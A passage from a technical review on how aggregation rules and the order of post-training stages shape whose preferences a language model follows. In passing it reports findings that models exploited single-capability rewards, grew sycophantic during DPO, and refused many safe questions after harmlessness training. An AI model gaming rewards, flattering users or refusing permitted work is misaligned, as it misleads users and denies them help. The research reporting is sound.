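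### Measuring what each person gains or loses

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to compare rules by their effects on individuals. They describe a choice between two responses by α, the difference between the responses' features. Person n has preference weights θₙ, so θₙ·α is how much that person prefers the first response. A model with weights θ chooses the first response with probability σ(θ·α). The model's impact is

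ψ = average of α × (σ(θ·α) − ½)

over the choices it will face once people are using it. The welfare of person n is θₙ·ψ, the average benefit to that person compared with a model that tosses a coin.

This description makes welfare a linear function of ψ, which is simpler than its dependence on the model's weights. The possible impacts also form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is possible too. Finding the best impact for a weighted population is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even if the developer sets a minimum level of welfare for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can produce any impact inside the set and come arbitrarily close to any impact on its edge.

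Suppose the model in the running example has to choose between A and B, between A and C, and between B and C equally often. The table gives the welfare of a member of each group.

| Rule | Majority member | Minority member | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted utilitarian | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.40 |
| Pooled training | 0.27 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| Random dictatorship by person | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.24 |
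| Utilitarian, nobody below zero | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Max-min | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Under the first three rules, members of the minority would be better off with a coin toss. The fourth rule maximises average welfare while leaving nobody worse off than a coin toss would. Under this rule, the model always chooses C over A or B, and chooses A over B 75% of the time. Average welfare is lower than under the unrestricted utilitarian rule, but higher than under random dictatorship.

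Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a minimum of this kind works by giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here it raises the minority's weight from 0.2 to 0.8, equal to the majority's, as under the sum rule. A developer who wanted to protect the minority could therefore deliberately set the same weights that staged training with a moving reference produces by default.

A model from pooled training doesn't always choose the more popular response, so it benefits the majority less than the utilitarian rule does and harms the minority less. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the questions in training match those in use, pooled training has the same impact as picking a random labeller for each question and copying that person's choice.

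The paper also proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people lean mildly the other way. The loss was limited in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot responses. On the chatbot data, from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, the utilitarian rule, pooled training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Setting a minimum for each person prevented this but somewhat reduced average welfare, and most of that reduction was due to a small number of people whose minimums were hard to meet.

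These welfare figures depend on a linear model of preferences, which used only 15 features for the chatbot data. How strongly people feel is also estimated from how consistently they choose, so careless labelling reduces a person's influence here too.

### Avoiding a single compromise

All of these rules give everyone the same policy. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that accommodate several sets of values. Ali and colleagues summarise three approaches: presenting several reasonable responses, letting a user or developer steer the model to a chosen perspective, and matching the distribution of views in a population.

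A model that presents a range of views might answer the prompt about a loss with both secular and religious comfort. This works well for advice but poorly for decisions that allow only one action, such as whether to refuse a request. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

A steerable model would give a religious user B and a secular user A, so both groups would get their favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to build one, including separate reward models for different groups and small adjustments for individual users. However, the model has to learn or guess what the user believes, and it may reinforce those beliefs. Steering also doesn't determine what a model should do when one user's request affects other people.

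Distributional matching means answering in proportion to the population, with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. This keeps the minority's view visible, but if the model doesn't know who is asking, a random user gets their own group's favourite only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if the model always answered A. Matching makes more sense where variety is valuable in itself, as in creative writing, or where researchers use a model to simulate public opinion.

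Training on each group in stages and keeping only the last model gives up these options. Saving each group's data separately, or training a model for each group, would keep them available.

### What changes in trained models

The choice of rule measurably affects real models. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same toxicity ratings, using five different methods to handle disagreement between raters. The table gives the average change in toxicity score across seven models, compared with no fine-tuning.

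| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Some of this is probably due to the amount of data, since raters usually disagreed and keeping only unanimous cases discards most of the dataset. But averaging and majority voting both reduce each case to a single rating, and averaging still did much better. In this experiment, the method of combining the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they were. Switching from men's ratings to women's lowered toxicity by 0.035, less than half the difference between majority voting and keeping every rating.

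Lower toxicity isn't the same as better representation, though. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs, so the experiment shows which method came closest to that judge's standard. A group that already found the responses inoffensive might not consider the largest reduction in toxicity the best result.

Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers use majority voting, replacing divided labels with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model, which turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule. In the running example, the order stays A, C, B, but the 53–47 result between A and C counts as much as a landslide would.

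An aggregation rule can choose only from the responses it is given. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four replies from a typical model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no reply expressing traditional values or none expressing survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. If the replies to the prompt about a loss had included only A and C, the minority could have got C at best, even if the rule had made it dictator.

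They addressed this by asking a model for four responses at once that reflect diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and fine-tuning on the more varied sets could steer models towards values that fine-tuning had barely been able to teach before. They used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset.

The dataset is also useful for comparing aggregation rules because it records which of its 3,603 annotators gave each label, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Max-min and random dictatorship need this kind of information, which HH-RLHF lacks. Ten people per prompt is still a small sample for studying minorities. If a group makes up 20% of the population, a random sample of ten will miss it entirely about 11% of the time.

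### Priority by design and priority by order

A developer may want some preferences to override others. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets such an explicit priority, though between objectives rather than groups of people. A model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved response. In each training pair, the more harmless response is preferred, and helpfulness decides only when the two are tied on harmlessness.

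All the pairs go into one training run. Huang and colleagues considered fully optimising harmlessness and then improving helpfulness without reducing harmlessness, but concluded that this isn't feasible for neural networks.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on SafeRLHF improved from 9.62 to 9.90 on harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 on helpfulness. On WildGuard, a dataset outside its training data, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, a tradeoff that a strict priority on harmlessness allows.

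The priority in SPA is less strict than it sounds, because the training loss weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' total scores. If one response is a point more harmless and a point less helpful than the other, their totals are equal and the pair has a weight of zero. Training therefore ignores equal trade-offs between the objectives, which are among the cases a priority rule should settle.

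Even so, anyone can read the intended priority from how SPA builds its pairs, and shuffling the data doesn't change it. Priority that comes from training order is easier to get wrong. A developer might put safety first in the schedule because it matters most, but that order gives safety the least protection under the last-only rule and no priority under the sum rule.

If SPA's rule for building pairs gave the minority priority over the majority, the final ranking would be B, C, A, the same as when the model is trained on the minority's preferences last with a fixed reference. But the developer would have had to write down that 20% of the people overrule the other 80%.

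### What explicit rules leave to the developer

Max-min is an explicit rule, but its result still depends on how the developer divides people into groups, as the result of staged training does. Suppose the developer divides the people in the running example by age instead of by their views, and each age group contains the same 80–20 mix of views. Every age group then scores A at 1.6 on average and C at 1.5. Max-min now chooses A, and so does the sum rule if each group's scores equal these averages.

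Pooled training and the size-weighted utilitarian rule avoid this problem because they count labels or people, not groups. Their results depend instead on whom the developer recruits and, for pooled training, on how many labels each person gives. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights and minimum levels of welfare gives power to whoever chooses them. They add that developers who use pooled training already make such choices through recruitment, and leave open who should make them.

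Staged training can also be an explicit aggregation rule. With a moving reference and exact training, a developer can choose each group's β so that the group's weight matches its population share, as in an earlier example. A developer who published those settings and the reason for them would disclose as much as one who published a utilitarian formula. The objection to a training order applies mainly when the developer chose the groups, the reference and the length of each stage for convenience, without working out whose preferences those choices favoured.

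## Why pipelines use a given order, and whether the reasons justify priority

Developers who publish their training recipes usually explain why they put the stages in a particular order. Their reasons mostly concern test scores and computing costs, and few would justify giving one group's preferences more weight than another's.

### Three published recipes

NVIDIA researchers have published two recipes with different orders, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a third recipe, from a team that builds open models at Swiss public research institutions. All three recipes begin with SFT.

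| Recipe | Stages after SFT, in order | Source of the preference judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF, exact instructions, mathematics, programming, software engineering | Human annotators, plus pairs built from model outputs |
| Yang and colleagues | Exact instructions, mixed skills, distillation from earlier versions, RLHF, long documents, programming, software engineering | Human annotators and chatbot users, plus synthetic safety data |
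| Xu and colleagues | Long documents, tasks with checkable answers, DPO, a written charter (smaller model only) | AI judges |

Wang and colleagues train general skills before specialised ones so that general training doesn't overwrite the specialised skills. They put RLHF, which trains the model on people's preferences, first partly to prepare it for maths, because RLHF makes answers shorter and less repetitive, which helps the model finish long problems within its length limit. Training on one skill at a time also keeps the engineering simple, since checking a maths answer is far faster than checking code by running it.

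The developers tried other orders. An early version trained on maths and programming before RLHF, but maths training took far fewer steps on a model that had already been through RLHF. Swapping RLHF with the instruction-following stage gave "much worse results". In the order they kept, RLHF cut the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of exact instruction-following from 70.8% to 50.1%. The next stage raised it to 90.4%, while a measure of general answer quality fell only from 90.1 to 88.0.

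Three months later, Yang and colleagues put the instruction stage before RLHF. They had found that instruction training could lower human-preference scores, whereas RLHF barely affected instruction-following, so RLHF could come later and repair the damage. Changes to RLHF probably explain why it no longer caused the 20-point drop seen in the first recipe. The new stage lasted about 30 steps instead of 800, used a different kind of reward model, and penalised the model for moving away from its reference policy, which the first version didn't do. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves.

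The Apertus recipe comes closest to training on one constituency's preferences last. In its DPO stage, AI judges rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness. In the charter stage, an AI judge reads each response alongside the charter and suggests improvements, and the model learns to answer as if it had seen those suggestions. The charter's 11 articles draw on Swiss and global constitutional norms. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers checked them in a survey of 163 Swiss residents.

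But Xu and colleagues give technical reasons for the design of this stage. They kept it short so that it wouldn't disturb earlier skills, and they released their 70-billion-parameter model without it because maths scores had fallen in tests. After the release, they traced the fall to inconsistent settings in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces for the model. The larger model therefore missed its final training on a charter of Swiss values because of a configuration error.

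The final position in the training order would have added little in any case. DPO had already raised the larger model's charter score by 21.3 points, although its judges weren't applying the charter. With the settings fixed, the charter stage improved charter alignment by only another 2.4%.

None of the three recipes presents its order as a choice between groups of people. Developers also test whether to include a stage more readily than they test where to put it. Xu and colleagues compared the smaller model's instruction-following after DPO alone (86.1%), after reinforcement learning alone (85.8%), and after reinforcement learning followed by DPO (89.6%). *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, found that reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than straight after SFT. Both comparisons support using the two stages together, but neither includes the reverse order.

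### Replacing old views and combining different ones

Whether later data deserve more weight depends on how they relate to the earlier data. Research on belief change distinguishes two cases. In revision, new information replaces old information because it is more accurate or the world has changed. In merging, several sources disagree and someone has to combine them.

Giving priority to the newest information makes sense when it revises what came before. *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, by Eiter, Fink and colleagues, studies programs that store knowledge as rules and update it as their environment changes. When two rules conflict, the newer one prevails, and older rules stay in force unless a newer one contradicts them. If the old rules imply that a shop is open and a new rule states that it has closed, nobody would want a compromise between the two.

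Combining the labels of two groups that disagree about tone or religion is a case of merging, because neither group's labels correct the other's. In *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion*, Liau ranks sources by reliability, as Meyer does. If the ranking is incomplete, Liau accepts only conclusions that hold under every complete ranking compatible with it.

The same test works for training orders. If no group has a better claim than another, a developer could compute the result of every order and trust only the pairwise rankings that every order produces. In the running example with a fixed reference, training on the majority last ranks the responses A, C, B, and training on the minority last ranks them B, C, A. Every pair is reversed, so the developer could trust none of the pairwise rankings. With exact training and a moving reference, both orders put C first and leave A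 and B tied.

A developer might still have reasons to give one group more weight when merging preferences. For example, the group's members might be the model's main users, or the people its mistakes would harm most. But these reasons depend on who is in the group, and would be just as strong if the group's data had arrived first.

### Arrival dates and engineering convenience

A developer who adds new data to a finished model trains on the data in order of arrival, whether or not anyone considers arrival time a reason to use that order. The stated justifications for the three recipes don't include arrival dates. Suppose annotators in two countries answer the same questions in the same month, but one contractor delivers the labels in March and the other in June. The June labels are neither more accurate nor more current, so their later delivery is no reason to give them more weight. If swapping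 the delivery dates would swap the groups' influence, the difference in influence is unjustified.

Engineering convenience has the same weakness. NVIDIA's developers reversed the order of RLHF and instruction training because the model and the training methods had changed. If those stages had contained the preferences of two countries, the countries would have swapped places in the order even though nobody in either had changed their mind. Yang and colleagues describe optimising the "highest-priority domains", but these are skills such as mathematics, and ranking skills is not a way to decide whose preferences matter most.

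Convenience can still justify the order if the developer corrects any unequal influence it causes, for instance by adjusting β or the length of each stage. But separate stages aren't always the most practical choice. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several stages of reinforcement learning that each mix instruction-following, human preferences and tool use. Its developers found that when they trained on one capability alone, the model often learned to exploit that capability's reward and got worse at everything the stage left out. *GLM-5* (2026) also warns that optimising objectives in sequence can gradually degrade earlier skills, and its developers added a final stage to recover them.

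### Training safety last

Some pipelines deliberately put safety near the end. The training sequence in *ACLArena* (2026) ends with a safety stage just before deployment, and A.X K2's developers added safety data in their later stages. The obvious argument for this order is that further training might erode safe behaviour, so nothing should come after safety training.

This is a fairly good reason to give safety priority over other objectives where people agree about what is harmful. Few groups of users would want a model to help someone make a bomb. The reason is much weaker where people disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men and women rated the toxicity of the same responses differently, so a stage that trains a model to avoid toxic language also teaches it some people's standard of toxicity. Putting that stage last could give its annotators extra influence over how the model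 handles jokes, political arguments and religious criticism. A developer who wanted the protection without the extra influence could limit the final stage to harms that all the groups recognise.

Late training may also fail to provide the protection. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far to training on opposed groups in turn. They used US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. With SFT, they trained eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers, varying the Democratic share from 0% to 100%. They then trained each copy further on a new mixture.

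When the second stage was also SFT, the first stage hardly mattered, which is close to the last-only rule. Each copy became balanced when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the second dataset were Democratic, whatever its initial leaning. When the second stage was DPO, a balanced dataset left each copy near its initial leaning, and removing an extreme leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers. Both DPO results fit the sum rule.

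The initial leaning persisted most when DPO came next, followed by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several answers sampled from the model. Liu and colleagues point out that the model learns little from GRPO when nearly all the sampled answers are the same. If a group's data came last in such a pipeline, the model might no longer produce the answers that group wanted to reward.

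Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change the models' answers after two-stage training. Some models were neutral after the first stage and learned a Republican leaning only in the second. One intervention, which left the weights unchanged, flipped 10% of these models' answers, compared with 2% for models that had leaned Republican from the first stage. This result concerns political opinions rather than safety behaviour, but it is a reason to doubt that training a behaviour last makes it hard to change. Developers who worry about users talking a model out of its safeguards may do better to include safety data throughout training.

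### Following current opinion

The best case for giving later data priority is that people have changed their minds. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a war can change attitudes towards a country and a pandemic can change attitudes towards governments. A model trained on old feedback could express views that its users have abandoned. If a developer asks the same population again and gets a different answer, the new answer revises the old one and should replace it.

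The argument applies only to a population that the developer has asked again. Suppose the older dataset comes from Germany and the newer one from Brazil. If the labels differ, the reason may be only that Germans and Brazilians disagree. To show that opinion had changed, the developer would need new labels from Germany. Those would be a reason to replace the old German labels, but not to give less weight to anyone else's.

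Even when revision is right, training on the new data last may not achieve it. Suppose 80% of a group used to prefer response A to response B, but only 40% do now. Suppose also that the original model gives A and B equal probability, β is 1, and every training stage reaches its exact optimum.

| Procedure | Probability of A after training on the new labels |
|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 40% |
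| DPO, moving reference | 73% |
| New labels only, starting from the original model | 40% |

With a moving reference, the old labels set the odds of A at 4 to 1. The new labels multiply those odds by two-thirds, which leaves A well ahead even though most of the group now prefers B. Training combines the group's old and new opinions as if they came from two different groups. A fixed reference gives the right result for this group, but it could also erase what the model learned from every other group. The safest way to update the model after a change of opinion is to replace the group's old labels with the new ones and retrain on everyone's data, which takes more computation than adding another stage.

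### Protecting careful early feedback

González Barman and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that newer feedback may be worse than the feedback it displaces. A developer might begin with trained annotators who follow detailed instructions, then continue with quick reactions from users, which are cheaper and noisier. Repeated training on those reactions could erase what the model learned from the annotators' careful judgments. They suggest letting higher-quality feedback change the model more, limiting changes to the parameters that matter most for what the model learned earlier, or mixing the early feedback back in.

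The paper is philosophical and doesn't test how much early feedback a real model loses, but its concern is reasonable. That concern also weakens the case for putting user feedback last, because revision presumes that new information is at least as good as the old. When feedback is about facts, careful annotators should usually override hurried users, regardless of who came first.

Careful labeling isn't enough to justify priority when the feedback concerns values. González Barman and colleagues describe the annotators behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and selected them partly for how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content agreed with a standard. In a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Almost 90% had a degree, and none was over 64. By 2024, users in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers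 with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Protecting the early feedback would preserve better labels, but it would also favor the views of a small, highly educated group over those of a much larger one. Users who rate answers aren't a representative sample either, so neither dataset deserves automatic priority on contested questions.

González Barman and colleagues are right that optimising objectives in sequence often sets priorities that nobody has examined. But their claim that it "necessarily prioritises certain objectives over others" is too strong, because sequential training can add up the groups' scores without favouring any position in the sequence.

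Poor feedback can also have a lasting effect when it isn't the final stage of training. *Olmo 3*'s DPO data included 125,000 pairs labeled by a simple heuristic and 125,000 judged by a GPT model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user when it shouldn't) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the heuristic pairs alone at the same stage, so the content of the data mattered.

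### Feedback from users who chose the model

Recent user feedback has another weakness as a guide to current opinion, because a model's behaviour affects who uses it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) simulates 5,000 users and four AI models that start out nearly alike. In each round, users tend to choose the model closest to their own politics. Each model then moves towards the average view of the users it attracted, while a separate force pulls all four towards a common baseline.

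The models' initial and final political positions correlated at 0.974. A model that began slightly to the left of the others attracted left-leaning users, learned from them and usually ended up even further to the left of the other models. These early differences lasted because they determined which users gave each model feedback, even though the first round had no special weight in the updates and each model kept receiving new feedback.

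Two changes to the simulation support this explanation. When Törnberg and colleagues randomly reassigned the feedback among the models, the models barely diverged, although users chose between them as before. Training every model on feedback from all the users also suppressed the divergence.

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that models learn their audience's politics. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models, one on synthetic feedback from an audience that was 90% Democrats and the other on synthetic feedback from one that was 90% Republicans. The two models in a pair gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions, depending on the model family. In a smaller test, the models' answers differed on 32% of questions when they learned from separate feedback, but on only 4% when both learned from the whole population.

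The 90–10 split is deliberately extreme, and nobody has tested whether real users would notice the resulting differences and switch models because of them. In the simulation, the initial gaps widened only when both users and models were responsive enough. The problem is possible but undocumented, though it still gives developers a reason to compare users' ratings with those of a random sample of the public before treating the latest feedback as evidence that opinion has changed.

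## Training methods that reduce dependence on the order

A developer with no good reason to favour later groups can change the training so that the order matters less. Researchers have tested these methods on objectives and tasks, not on groups of people with opposing views. Each method also has settings that affect how much each dataset counts, so a developer who removes the effect of order must still choose how to weight the datasets.

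### Taking turns within one run

The most direct remedy is to stop training on one dataset at a time. Fernando and colleagues, who proved that DPO followed by SFT can leave a lasting gap, propose two ways of alternating between the two losses. Their ALRIGHT method makes a random choice before every step. It takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise, so on average it follows the gradient of

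λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss

For a linear model, they prove that the expected gap between this combined loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T, where T is the number of steps. Increasing T from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts that bound to about a sixth of its value.

Their other method, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is above the lowest value it could reach alone, multiplies the two gaps by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the objective with the larger weighted gap. The developer first has to estimate those lowest values by training on each dataset separately. Checking both losses at every step is slow, but when Fernando and colleagues checked only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the objectives.

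In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers with responses from HH-RLHF. The model won 57% to 66% of comparisons after sequential training, 86% to 88% with ALRIGHT and 84% to 87% with MAXRIGHT. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were between 72% and 76% for every method. Computing both losses at every step gave similar results but took up to 58% longer.

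That overhead arises because DPO and SFT use different losses and data formats. But two groups' preference datasets share a format and a loss, so a developer can shuffle the comparisons together. If both groups use the same fixed reference model, alternating between them amounts to training on the pooled data, with λ as one group's weight.

If MAXRIGHT were applied to groups, it would train next on the group for which the model falls furthest short of the best it could do for that group alone. The comparison with that best result matters because no model can closely fit the labels of a group whose members disagree. With λ at ½, MAXRIGHT's target in the running example puts C first regardless of the groups' sizes. Pooled training also puts C first when the groups are equally large.

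### Random and repeated orders

A developer who can't mix the data, for instance because each hospital keeps its own records, can still randomise the order. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, study this in the linear model with fixed targets, where every stage fits its dataset perfectly. They prove that if some set of weights fits all the datasets, average forgetting in a random order shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer, even if no dataset appears twice.

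Each stage moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the current dataset. By Pythagoras' theorem, each move reduces the squared distance to the joint solution by the square of the move's length. The squared lengths therefore can't add up to more than the initial squared distance, so most moves in a long sequence must be small. If the next dataset is drawn at random, a small move suggests that the model already fits most of the datasets fairly well. This inference can fail if a fixed order always puts similar datasets next to each other, as in the chain of similar groups described earlier.

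Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting after k stages is at most proportional to 1/k^¼, however many weights the model has. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a newer result by Attia and colleagues that improves this bound to 13/√k, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. Even the improved bound is uninformative until k exceeds 169, which with 20 groups is about nine rounds' worth of random draws. Actual forgetting may fall much faster, since the bound covers the worst case.

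Repeating one fixed order also reduces forgetting, but the number of groups matters more. For T groups, the worst-case forgetting after k stages is at least proportional to T²/k. Doubling the number of groups can therefore at least double the number of rounds needed to reach the same level of forgetting.

If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no weights fit both and these guarantees don't apply. In that case, with a fixed reference, randomizing the order only randomizes which group goes last.

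A developer could also choose the order deliberately. Tsipory and colleagues studied greedy orders, in which the next dataset is always the one with the largest current error or the one that would move the weights furthest. Greedy orders beat random ones in simulations with 50 regression tasks and in an experiment with 50 image-classification tasks. But they can fail badly if each dataset appears only once. The researchers constructed collections of datasets for which the final loss stays near or above an eighth of the maximum, however long the sequence. Allowing repeats fixes this, and so does starting with a greedy order and switching to a random one when the changes to the weights become small.

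A single greedy pass has a further drawback for groups of people. If the developer always picks the group with the largest error, the last group gets the final stage even though it was never worse served than the group chosen ahead of it.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes some of the earlier groups' data into each later stage. The right amount depends on the reference policy. Suppose two groups have equally large datasets, and each prefers its own response 80% of the time. Suppose also that β is 1, the original model gives both responses equal probability, and training is exact. The table gives the final probability of the first group's preferred response.

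| Share of the first group's data replayed in the second stage | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 25% | 32% | 65% |
| All | 50% | 80% |

With a fixed reference, the last stage alone determines the result, so the groups have equal influence only if the developer replays all the earlier data, which is the same as pooled training. With a moving reference, the reference policy already includes the first group's scores, so replay counts that group's labels a second time. Full replay then gives the first group everything it wants. A developer who adds replay to prevent forgetting could therefore turn a neutral procedure into one that favours the first group.

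*COPR* (2024) is an early method that combines replay with a penalty. For each replayed prompt, it uses the relative probabilities that the ideal policy of the earlier stage would give to several responses. The penalty applies when the model is further from these probabilities than it was at the start of the current stage, and it grows for as long as that remains true. Taken literally, this constraint would prevent the second group from changing the relative probabilities of those responses at all if the first stage had reached its exact optimum, because the model would start the second stage with no drift and the constraint would allow none.

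The experiments used three tasks (answering questions, summarising posts and continuing film reviews) instead of groups of people. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored an average of 0.774 with COPR and 0.758 with DPO when both methods replayed 5% of the old data. Without the penalty, COPR's score fell to 0.700. COPR's average ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 across four task orders. The paper treats this variation as minimal, but it is about five times the reported spread between random seeds, which was 0.003 to 0.005. The comparison of orders gives only averages over tasks, so it doesn't show which tasks gained from their positions.

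### Protecting earlier stages without their data

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, present a method (SPO) that protects earlier objectives using the saved outputs of earlier models. Each stage maximises the new reward while keeping the earlier rewards above set thresholds. For two stages, the exact solution is

π₂(y) = π₁(y) × exp((α × r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β) / Z

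where α sets the strength of the protection. Since π₁ already contains the first group's scores, substituting it gives

π₂(y) = π₀(y) × exp((1 + α) × f₁(y) + f₂(y)) / Z

The first group gets a weight of 1 + α and the second a weight of 1. Setting α to zero gives ordinary staged DPO with a moving reference, and hence the sum rule. With three stages and the same α throughout, the weights are 1 + 2α, 1 + α and 1. Lou and colleagues used an α of 0.1, which has a mild effect over two stages but would give the first of fifteen groups 2.4 times the weight of the last. In the running example, the first group's favourite overtakes the compromise only if α is above 2.

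In exact training with a moving reference, then, earlier groups don't have the disadvantage that SPO corrects. In practice, they can have a large one, as an experiment in the SPO paper shows. Lou and colleagues trained a model in four stages, each rewarding a different marker word. The preferred response always contained that stage's marker, while each of the other markers appeared at random in 10% of responses. The table shows how often the final model's responses contained each marker.

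| Method | First marker | Second marker | Third marker | Fourth marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged DPO, moving reference | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% |

Lou and colleagues ran only one order, but the markers are arbitrary, so the differences between them probably come from their positions. Under the sum rule, all four markers should appear about equally often. Staged DPO instead came close to the last-only rule, even with a moving reference. This is much stronger evidence for a last-group advantage than the small position effects in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. The design makes such a result more likely, because every label in a stage favours the same marker. DPO's scores then have no finite limit, and training can push the model so far that the nearly linear account fails. A group whose members all agree on something could have the same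 effect.

SPO kept all four markers fairly common, and the first was the most common. SPO had a similar effect on objectives. When models were trained on helpfulness and then for five passes on harmlessness data that included many refusals, the staged DPO model refused 46% of a set of safe questions and the SPO model refused none.

*φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) weights each preference pair by multiplying its DPO loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the current policy, measured against its reference, assigns to the recorded preference. When γ is 2, a pair with a p of 0.5 gets 25 times the weight of a pair with a p of 0.9, so training concentrates on preferences the model hasn't yet learned.

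Truong and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images in five fields in turn, including medicine and finance, using the previous stage's model as the reference. Accuracy on earlier fields fell by an average of 0.37 points, compared with 1.33 for ordinary DPO. With γ raised to 5, the drop was 1.29 points. They call the method fair because it reduces the advantage of question types that are common in the data, but they didn't study fairness between people. These results cover only one order of the fields, so they measure forgetting, not the effect of a field's position.

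The weighting could help a small group whose preferences the model keeps getting wrong, even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it. It would also amplify labelling mistakes, which the loss does not distinguish from the group's preferences. It also makes the model favour clear majority preferences less strongly. If 80% of labels favour one response, β is 1, γ is 2 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the loss is lowest when the model chooses the majority's response only 63% of the time.

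### Keeping updates apart

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent interference by restricting which weight changes a later stage can make. They split the first stage's weight changes into separate directions and rank these by size. The next stage can use only directions in which the first stage changed the weights little. To decide how many to allow, they artificially enlarge the changes along some of these directions and measure how much the fit to the first dataset suffers. By default, they keep at least two-thirds of the original fit.

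In the earlier two-weight example, the weights are (1, 0) after group 1's stage. If group 2's stage can change only the second weight, it ends at (1, −1.33), which satisfies both groups.

The protection fails in the opposite order, because group 2's stage changes nothing and so leaves no direction to protect. Group 2 then does as badly as in ordinary training. Groups that want opposite gaps on the same pair are a harder case, because the second group needs the direction that the method blocks. The result then reflects only the first group's preference.

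Lin and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. The table gives the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged harmless, and the win rate for helpfulness. The figures for harmlessness-first DPO come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

| Method | Trained first | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
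| DPO | Harmlessness | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | Helpfulness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| OrthAlign | Harmlessness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign | Helpfulness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

OrthAlign made the model much more harmless in both orders. Compared with DPO, it roughly halved the position effect for harmlessness, from 8.5 points to 4.6, but hardly changed the effect for helpfulness, which went from 9.9 to 9.3. If the objectives were groups, each would therefore still prefer to go last. Lin and colleagues conclude that OrthAlign is robust to order because the average of the two measures changes only from 79.6% to 77.3%, but the two measures change in opposite directions, which partly cancel in the average.

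These effects are several times larger than those Bhandari and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues made three passes through the data instead of one, which may be part of the reason.

OrthAlign's main theorem is meant to limit how much the safety score can fall, but as stated it limits how much the score can rise. Reversing the sign of the assumed curvature would give the intended limit.

The number of directions in which the later training stage can still change the model acts as a weight between the objectives. In one test, raising this number from 12 to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%.

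*STAGE* instead controls when each objective enters training. The two fifteen-stage runs described earlier are baselines that use SPO. Under SPO's formula, reversing the fifteen stages reverses the weights, so the two runs should differ even with exact training. If the objectives represented groups, a rule for admitting them would need as much scrutiny as an order, because a group that enters late or not at all may have less influence.

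### Combining separately trained models

A developer can avoid an order altogether by training one model per group, each from the original model, and combining the results afterwards. One way is to add up the changes in log-probability:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + w₁ × [log π₁(y) − log π₀(y)] + … + w_m × [log π_m(y) − log π₀(y)] + constant

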